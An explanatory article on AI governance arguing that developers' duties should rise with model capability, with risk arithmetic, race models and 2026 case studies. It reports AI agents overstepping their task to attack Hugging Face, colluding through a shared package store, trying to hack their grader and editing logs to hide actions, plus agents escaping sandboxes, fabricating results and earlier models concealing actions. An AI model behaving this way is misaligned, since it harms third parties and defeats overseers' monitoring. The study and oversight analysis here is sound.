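# Making AI developers' responsibility rise with the capability of their models

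## What it means for responsibility to rise with capability

Making responsibility rise with capability is a principle in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). It means that the more powerful a company's AI model is, the more care the company should take before it acts, the more scrutiny it should accept, and the more it should pay if the model does damage. The principle applies above all to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Policy researchers and the British government gave the principle its present form in 2023. By late 2026 it appeared in company policies and a few American state laws.

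### The models in question

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The set changes as companies train new models; *What are frontier AI models*, a memo for American lawmakers by the think tank Third Way, listed seven when it was published. Some writers, such as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), reserve the word "frontier" for highly capable models that could threaten public safety on a large scale, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control.

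Over time, the two definitions stop covering the same models. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer at the frontier in the relative sense, but it can still do everything it could when it was released. Anyone who attaches duties to "frontier models" has to decide which definition they mean.

Many developers keep their best models on their own computers and sell access over the internet. Others publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can freely study and build on such an open-weight model, but they can also undo its safeguards. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a computer science graduate student would have the skill to bypass the safety restrictions and tune the model for harmful use. Once the weights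 are published, the developer cannot take them back, whereas a developer that only sells access can cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

### The argument in three steps

The case for the principle is that the harm a model could do grows with its capability, but a developer in a race bears only part of that harm. So if each company sets its own duties, those duties will lag behind the power of its models.

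More capable models can do more harm, through misuse or misalignment. People misuse a model when they deliberately use it to hurt others, for example by breaking into a hospital's network. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, describes a case of misalignment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack into the "grader" scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire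 internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

That figure is one executive's forecast and may be badly off, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. If a more powerful model has the same fault as a weaker one, the worst case is worse. The *expected* harm isn't necessarily higher, since a stronger model may make fewer mistakes and its developer may guard it better.

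The claim about who bears the harm comes from economics. Suppose a factory could fit a filter to its chimney for £100,000, and that without the filter its smoke will cost the neighbours £300,000 in doctors' bills and ruined washing. An owner who looks only at the factory's accounts won't fit the filter. The owner saves £100,000, the neighbours lose £300,000, and the town is £200,000 worse off. The neighbours' loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides on the activity. Internalising the cost means making the decision-maker bear it. A town can do that by charging for smoke, or a court can by awarding damages. A law requiring the filter would also get it fitted, but the owner would then pay for prevention whatever the neighbours' bills would have been.

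Many of the harms that AI models can do fall on people other than their developers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, call this a typical market failure and give the example of someone using a model to make fake sexual images of a real person. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, which is not reflected in the product's price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on how taxes might correct such failures, adds more ordinary cases, such as the time and money that users spend checking a model's answers for errors. Its overall finding is that AI firms capture large private gains without bearing the full cost to society.

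The factory example makes the problem look easier than it is, because everyone can see the smoke and knows which chimney it came from. Harm from AI is often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and Bengio and colleagues note that private companies then have less reason to invest in safety. But the comparison is also too harsh on AI developers. A developer whose model does serious damage loses customers and may face lawsuits, so it bears some of the cost. AI research also brings benefits, not only harms, to people outside the company, so a duty heavy enough to stop useful work would hurt people too.

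The race among AI developers turns this gap into a lag, because arriving before rivals raises a developer's expected reward. If one company trims its testing to release sooner, the others come under pressure to do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the companies ending up in much the same relative positions as before, with all of them spending less on safety than they would have liked. Industry insiders told the Axios reporter Madison Mills that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety at all (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026). The pressure may also grow. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI says it sees early signs of AI speeding up AI development and expects this to intensify competition among developers and nations in ways that existing institutions cannot handle.

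Competition tends to reduce safety, but it does not always do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, cautions that incentives, liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all change the outcome. It calls for evidence of the effect in each setting before anyone assumes it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that competition can also push companies toward safer practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The mechanism is plausible where talent is scarce, but the evidence is his own recollection, and he grants that the commercial race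 to the bottom is "very real".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry's manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning the race in question and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. If the three steps are right, the answer is fairly clearly no, because even a perfectly honest executive has to compete with rivals.

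The three steps show why voluntary duties will fall short, but they do not show that compulsory ones will keep up with capability. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

### Taking care, answering and paying

"Responsibility" can mean at least three things in this debate, and people who agree that developers should have more of it often want different ones.

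The factory owner takes care by fitting the filter, answers to others by measuring the smoke, publishing the readings and letting an inspector in, and pays by settling the neighbours' bills when the filter fails. An AI developer takes care by testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting its weights from theft and holding it back if the safeguards are not ready. The developer answers to others by giving governments, outside evaluators and the public enough information to judge those decisions, and by accepting consequences if they find the decisions poor. The developer pays by compensating people the model harms.

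A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, it might test its models thoroughly but tell nobody what it found, or publish everything but have far too little money to cover a disaster.

Payment, care and answerability also scale differently. Payment rises with capability more or less automatically, because greater harm means a bigger bill, at least until the bill exceeds what the company owns. But Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice. Care and answerability don't rise automatically, so somebody has to write down how much more testing or disclosure a stronger model requires.

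When the duty begins matters as much as how heavy it is. A rule that starts at public release misses a model that the company uses only internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility "starts in training". This is a statement about care and doesn't commit Anthropic to any payment.

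The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to those who govern them. For many risks, they also assigned moderate to high responsibility to the businesses that deploy models, the suppliers of infrastructure and the users. Spreading responsibility adds layers of defence, but it can also create what the study calls an "accountability sink", where nobody takes on a duty because many people share it. The survey's data cannot settle how best to hold each party to account, but they support keeping the main duty on developers and governments and giving everyone else secondary responsibility.

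### Where the idea came from

The phrase "more compute, more responsibility" dates from 7 July 2023. Schuett and three colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford, used it in replying, in their own names, to a request from the White House's science office for advice on national AI priorities. They proposed that companies wanting access to more compute, the computing power used to train a model, should face additional reviews. The proposal rested on a general rule that regulatory burdens "should scale with the capabilities of the relevant models". They used compute as the measure of capability because, at the time, more of it predictably gave a more capable model. They called self-regulation and civil liability important but insufficient, and said they were unsure whether the next generation of models would justify licensing.

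In a British variant from the same year, GovAI (2023) recommended that the government consider tiered access to its planned, publicly funded AI Research Resource, so that users who wanted more computing power would have to demonstrate responsible use or accept outside review. Responsibility is easier to ask for as a condition of a public benefit than as a duty on a company that buys its own chips.

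Also in July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection and that governments would have to step in. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper did not represent their employers' views.

The second phrase came from government. On 27 October 2023, five days before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, ministers published a menu of safety practices for the few companies at the cutting edge. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) called for safety policies to be proportionate and based on capabilities, which it described as "the key driver of risk". One of the nine processes it set out was "responsible capability scaling", which it broke into seven practices:

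- assess risks before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring afterwards;
- set in advance the level of risk that is too high;
- commit in advance to extra safeguards at each such level;
- fit the safeguards to the stage of development or deployment;
- prepare to pause if a model reaches a level and the safeguards are missing;
- share the details with governments and other AI companies;
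- set up internal accountability and outside verification.

The two proposals differ in who decides what developers should do. Schuett and colleagues wanted a regulator to raise the burden, while the UK government left each company to judge which practices suited it and said explicitly that it was not mandating any combination of them.

Training compute has become a less reliable measure of a model's capability, because developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers. Voluntary safety policies have spread, and Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated theirs in 2025. According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, three US states had also enacted laws on such policies by August 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

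### The industry in December 2026

Those three American companies lead the field. The best open-weight models, which come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, are some months behind. The public cannot use the strongest models. More than two dozen sources told Mills in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Brinton's 24 November post, *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart by the evaluation group METR to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026, and found an average gap of about five points on a capability index. The points have no everyday meaning, so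 the estimate is better evidence that the gap exists than of how much it matters. People at both companies are now debating whether to stop releasing frontier models, and some are debating whether to train new ones at all.

### Who has to do what

Putting the principle into practice takes nine tasks, and no single body can do them all.

1. Judge whether a more capable model carries more risk. The company does this first, because it has the model; outside evaluators test its conclusions.
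2. Work out how much of that risk the company bears itself. Legislators and regulators need the answer before they can tell how large a correction to make.
3. Decide which developers and models carry the heavier duties. This is a job for the legislature.
4. Write a safety policy that holds up under competition. The company writes it.
5. Release a dangerous model in stages. The company decides on each stage, sometimes with a government looking on.
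6. Set the rules on who pays for catastrophic harm. Courts apply and develop them, and legislatures can change them.
7. Make sure the money exists. Insurers cover what they can, and companies or legislatures set up shared funds for losses beyond that.
8. Agree with competitors on safety and speed. The companies negotiate, but some forms of agreement need government support to be legal.
9. Check that developers meet their duties. Outside evaluators do the looking, and regulators and courts act on what they find.

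## Judging whether a more capable model carries more risk

A developer's newest model often makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, but it can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. A developer who calls it safer and a critic who calls it more dangerous can therefore both be right, each about part of the risk. Working out the total risk means combining how often the model fails with how much damage its failures do.

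### Failure rate, harm and use

The harm to expect from a model over a given period is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = failure rate × harm per failure × number of tasks

A failure here is any task that ends in harm, whether because the model made a mistake, pursued a goal nobody gave it, or helped a criminal it should have refused. The calculation below uses two invented models.

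| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Harm per failure | $100 | $10,000 |
| Number of tasks | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $10 million |

Model B fails a tenth as often per task as model A, but its users give it ten times as much work, so both models fail 1,000 times. B's expected harm is 100 times as high because each of its failures does, on average, 100 times as much harm.

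In practice, the three quantities tend to change together. People give a model more work, and more important work, because it has become reliable. A business that let model A draft its emails may let model B pay its suppliers.

For B to do no more harm than A, its failure rate would have to fall to one in a million tasks. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming B's lower rate with that confidence would therefore take about three million trials without a failure, on tasks that resemble real use.

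The calculation leaves out benefits. If each of B's ten million tasks is worth $5 to somebody, the gains are $50 million, and people may well want B despite the harm. The total is also the same for a thousand losses of $10,000 as for one loss of $10 million. A company can learn from the first few small losses and fix the fault, but it may get no warning before a single large one.

### A better-aligned model with a greater risk

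In April 2026, Anthropic made an argument of this kind about Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic described it as the best-aligned model it had released, but also wrote in the system card, the technical document that came with the model, that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report on the model, rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

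To explain how both statements could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide's skill then takes them to more remote and dangerous places.

Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that Mythos Preview's greater capability brings more risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it fails. It can also use methods that are harder to oversee, and people give it more autonomy, so they check less of its work.

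In the risk report, Anthropic splits the failure rate into two estimates, the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite the company's monitoring and security. Better alignment makes attempts rarer, but greater skill makes each attempt more likely to succeed. As a hypothetical example, if better training halved harmful attempts from two in a million tasks to one, but greater skill raised their success rate from 10% to 40%, the number of successful harmful acts would double.

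Anthropic was fairly reassured that Mythos Preview was unlikely to attempt harm, as it did not believe the model had dangerous, consistent goals of its own. But the model would sometimes take unwanted actions to get past obstacles in difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had covered up what they were doing.

Anthropic was less confident that an attempt would fail. Mythos Preview was very good at software engineering and cybersecurity, which made it better at working around restrictions. Anthropic's staff used it heavily in research, in training other models and in security work, sometimes without frequent human involvement. It could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of the things that worried the company, such as quietly doing poor work on safety research, hiding back doors in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Anthropic therefore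 could not rule those harms out based only on the limits to the model's permissions. Anthropic left harms from outside use off the list because only a small set of customers had access.

The older safety evidence also became less informative. Anthropic's earlier models had shown no signs of dangerous goals in months of heavy use, which is a reason to expect the next one to be similar. But the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases, so Anthropic gave that reasoning less weight. It had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle misalignment. Those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much weaker than Mythos Preview, so the results are a poor guide to how it would behave.

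Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that more capable models would need a higher standard of rigour.

It is less clear how confident the company was about meeting that need. When Anthropic first published the risk report on 7 April, it wrote that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later it changed this to an achievable path to "significant improvement", at least for the kinds of failure it had already identified in Mythos Preview. That is a weaker promise, since risks can rise even while a company gets better at dealing with the faults it knows about.

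The ratings "very low" and "higher" are a company's judgement of its own product, and they have no numbers attached, so an outsider can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. Still, it is believable that the risk rose, partly because an outside reviewer, METR, later reached a similar view. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. If that is right, this reason for thinking the risk is low will stop applying as the models improve.

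A developer can reduce the risk by limiting the work it gives a model, just as a climbing company can keep its best guide on easy slopes. Much of the extra risk from Mythos Preview came from the work that people chose to give it, and Anthropic could have given it less of that work.

### What a stronger model offers an attacker

The same arithmetic applies to misuse, where a failure means that the model helps somebody it should have refused. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, contains the best recent measurement of how much harm such a failure could do. AISI's tests include cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range named The Last Ones, a small, weakly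 defended company network to which AISI had deliberately added a way in.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts reviewed the security design, and AISI did not deliberately add a way in. AISI expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer than it did. The median times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

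| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, both Astra models did original security research: they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen that in its ranges before.

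AISI ran all of these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other conditions. The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching it. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold, though the models had no login details. They also had no internet access. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to get through. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show how much harder a test the model could pass.

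The lack of a security team in AISI's tests may matter most. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85%. On evading detection, it scored 52%, against the older model's 51%. The abilities Irregular observed also did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The newer model was clearly better at breaking in but barely better at going unnoticed, so a company with alert defenders might have stopped some of the intrusions AISI recorded.

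Even so, AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's results bear mainly on the second ability.

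The range measures how much harm a failure could do, but not how often the safeguards would fail. OpenAI reports that on its own set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the stronger model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

A fivefold improvement is substantial, but the refusal rate is only part of what anyone needs to know about the safeguards. If the average successful misuse of the new model does more than five times as much harm, total harm rises even with the same number of attempts. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give roughly an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can watch for repeated ones and restrict the account,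 so the true figure could be much lower.

### Many agents failing together

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. Amodei's example of a misaligned swarm comes from this incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI finding out what the agents had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

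OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But a fault in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents that couldn't solve theirs began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could use a shared store of software packages to leave each other messages. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

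Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. They went on to the attack because they assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added that check. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

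The episode shows a weakness in the three-factor calculation, or at least in the easy way of using it. A developer can measure the harm from one failure and multiply it by 700 only if the 700 agents fail separately. These agents divided up the work and shared results, and METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The harm from one failure therefore depended on how many other agents were failing at the same time, so testing a single agent could not have measured it.

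The attempts at concealment support Anthropic's concern about oversight. The agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the cases that METR saw were small, but a developer that relies on such records to catch misbehaviour may miss it if the model can edit them.

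OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, which METR calls "highly-persistent". The strongest model did not cause the incident, and OpenAI says that Astra, then still in preparation, had no part in it. The agents' persistence, large numbers and means of communicating seem to have mattered as much as raw ability, though they plainly needed considerable ability to break into a real company.

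METR had to rely on AI agents for much of its analysis, though it describes them as often unreliable, and its data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published account, although METR says the text notes any omissions that are important to its conclusions. These limits make the exact counts uncertain but cast little doubt on the main finding.

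A single incident can't show how often such things happen. METR had looked for other cases earlier in the year, with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR's report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had broken out of the closed environments they were supposed to work in, and others had made up results. The incidents show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents had carried out and how many incidents nobody noticed.

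### Cheap models and better defences

So far the evidence mostly supports the idea that stronger models carry more risk. But British organisations reported rather different attacks in the autumn of 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software, originally designed for testing defences, that lets an AI model carry out the steps of an attack. They combined it with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to other companies' models.

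The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The three factors explain how a weaker model can do more harm than a stronger one. If criminals make 1,000 attempts to misuse a well-guarded frontier model, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs victims $1 million, the total harm is $100 million. If they make 10,000 attempts with a weaker open-weight model whose safeguards have been removed, half succeed, and each success costs victims $50,000, the total is $250 million. The weaker model does far less harm per success, but criminals use it more often because it is easier to get, and they succeed more often because it has no safeguards.

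The NCSC's findings show that attackers can do plenty of damage without the most capable model in the world. They don't show that weak models are enough, because the cheap models attackers used may not have been weak. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier, and the resold access may also have included some of the strongest models on sale.

Other tests suggest that the choice of model sometimes matters very little. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the American consultancy Booz Allen, which had ranked models by the threat they posed. Cheap attack software removed the differences between them. When the testers planted a flaw, every model scored close to the maximum, whether it was American or Chinese, open or closed. When they used a real, unseen flaw in a large, widely used codebase, all nine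 frontier models scored zero.

Those two results are weaker evidence against a link between capability and risk than they look, because a test can't distinguish between models that all pass or all fail. On Zero Energy, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the Astra models always did. For some harms, a stronger model adds no risk because weaker models can already do what is needed, or because no model can yet. For others, a fairly small gain in capability can turn certain failure into near-certain success.

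Booz Allen found that one model declined a task because it had no login details, but a version of the same model tuned for cybersecurity work carried out the identical task. A refusal rate therefore applies only to a particular version in a particular setting. A failure rate estimated from the standard product may be badly wrong for a specialist version.

Strong models also help defenders of computer systems. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

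Each patch lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, so a model that finds flaws can reduce total harm even if criminals use it too. But a patch protects only those who install it, and many organisations leave known weaknesses open for years. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Martin also reports that current attack tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but defenders could lose that advantage if later tools are built for stealth.

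### When the most capable model is the most dangerous

Whether the most capable model is also the most dangerous depends on the harm. Attacks that rely on forgotten passwords and unpatched software don't require the most capable model, so the most dangerous model for these attacks is probably whichever one criminals can get cheaply, use in bulk and run without safeguards. Heavier duties on the leading developers would do little to stop them.

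But when weaker models can't do the harm at all, the strongest models are the most dangerous, unless their developer makes misuse rare enough, or access narrow enough, to offset their capability. In December 2026, weaker models seem to have been unable to break into a network like Zero Energy without human help, at least among the three models AISI tested. Rival developers may have equally capable models, but AISI hasn't yet tested them on the range.

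The link between capability and risk is probably strongest for misaligned models used inside the companies that develop them. Companies give their best models the most sensitive work and the least supervision, and these models are the best at evading the supervision that remains. But the Hugging Face incident suggests that watching only the top model isn't enough, since a prototype that was never going on sale did most of the damage.

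The answer also changes over time. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a model that one company controls and guards, but open-weight developers may match it some months later. If they match GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone will be able to run a model that capable without safeguards, perhaps for a few hundred dollars or less per attack. The ability could then be more dangerous than it was when one company controlled it, unless defenders have by then fixed the weaknesses it exploits.

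A lower failure rate helps, but it isn't enough to show that a new model carries less risk. The developer should also have to state how much people will use the model, what permissions it will have and how much harm the worst failure could do with those permissions. It should test many copies working together as well as one alone. Until the developer can show that failures have become rare enough to offset these other factors, it is sensible to assume that a more capable model with the same access or more carries more risk than the one before it.

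## Working out how much of the risk a racing developer bears

A developer that knows its next model carries more risk may still hurry to release it. Researchers have modeled this choice mathematically since at least 2013. These mathematical models show how the incentives interact and which changes would weaken them, though they can't predict what a particular company will do.

### Trading safety for speed

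In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

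A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. A team that trims its safety slightly gets a slightly better chance of winning, but it adds some risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win anyway, so the added risk weighs less in its decision. The two effects balance at

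safety = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

where *n* is the number of teams and *µ* is the highest skill a team can have. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the probability is 80%.

Information makes this race more dangerous. If two teams each learn their own skill, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that learns it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions. The probability is also 67% if each team learns both skills. The stronger team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1.

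Armstrong and colleagues found two exceptions. When teams don't much mind losing and skill matters little, making every team's skill public can be safer than having each team know only its own. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a highly skilled team is then more likely to win and has less need to take risks.

### Why the pressure is strongest early on

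Developers probably feel this pressure most while their industry is young and growing fast. Customers have not yet settled on a supplier, so a company that leads now may win business that it keeps for years. The leading companies are also close together, and in the race just described, developers have the strongest reason to cut precautions when the lead is narrow.

A developer can see the value of being first in its sales figures, but the costs of carelessness are hard to see. Motor insurers have records of millions of accidents, so they can charge reckless drivers more. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, so a careless developer may pay no more for insurance or borrowing than a careful one. The law is also unsettled, and a company that can't tell whether a court would hold it responsible can easily plan as if it will never have to pay damages.

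These conditions may ease as losses produce data and courts decide cases. But the models will be more capable by then, so a legislature that waits for this evidence will wait through the most dangerous part of the race.

### What would persuade a developer to wait a month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how large a safety gain would persuade a racing developer to slow down. Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A developer that spends a larger share reaches the end of the period sooner but has less time to learn how to make its models safe.

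Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year comes to 0.12, which means about an 11% probability of catastrophe.

The calculation uses five quantities:

- *V* is the hazard that disappears if every developer takes one month longer;
- *N* is the number of developers;
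- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later;
- *κ* (kappa) measures how much a head start helps in winning the commercial prize: each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e*<sup>*κ*</sup>, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718;
- *π* (pi) is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end, with the rest divided equally among the developers.

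Suppose that all *N* developers are level and one of them considers waiting an extra month.

1. Its whole payoff arrives a month later, so it loses a fraction *r* of its value.
2. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. Its chance was 1/*N*, and a month's delay lowers that by about *κ* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). The prize makes up a fraction *π* of what the developer expects to receive, so the lower chance costs it a fraction *κπ*(*N* − 1)/*N* of its expected payoff.
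3. In return, it is safer. But its own models create only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so by waiting alone it removes only *V*/*N*.

The developer accepts the delay if the gain in the third step is at least as large as the two costs:

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κπ*(*N* − 1)/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The calculation changes under a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once. All of them wait, so the whole of *V* disappears. Nobody falls behind, so the prize no longer affects the calculation and the only loss from waiting is the discount. The developers as a group gain from the delay whenever *V* is at least *r*.

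In Gan's baseline there are three developers, *r* is 0.25%, *κ* is 7.5% and *π* is 0.5. A racing developer therefore requires

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the 0.25% required under a common rule. Take a month's delay that would remove 5% of hazard. The three developers together would gain twenty times what the delay cost them, yet none of them would choose it alone.

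Impatience accounts for 0.25% of the 8.25%. Another 0.5% arises because a developer that slows down protects its rivals' businesses as well as its own, but gets no reward for protecting theirs. The remaining 7.5% comes from the fear of losing the prize.

### What a common rule changes

The table gives Gan's results for different kinds of race.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
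|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

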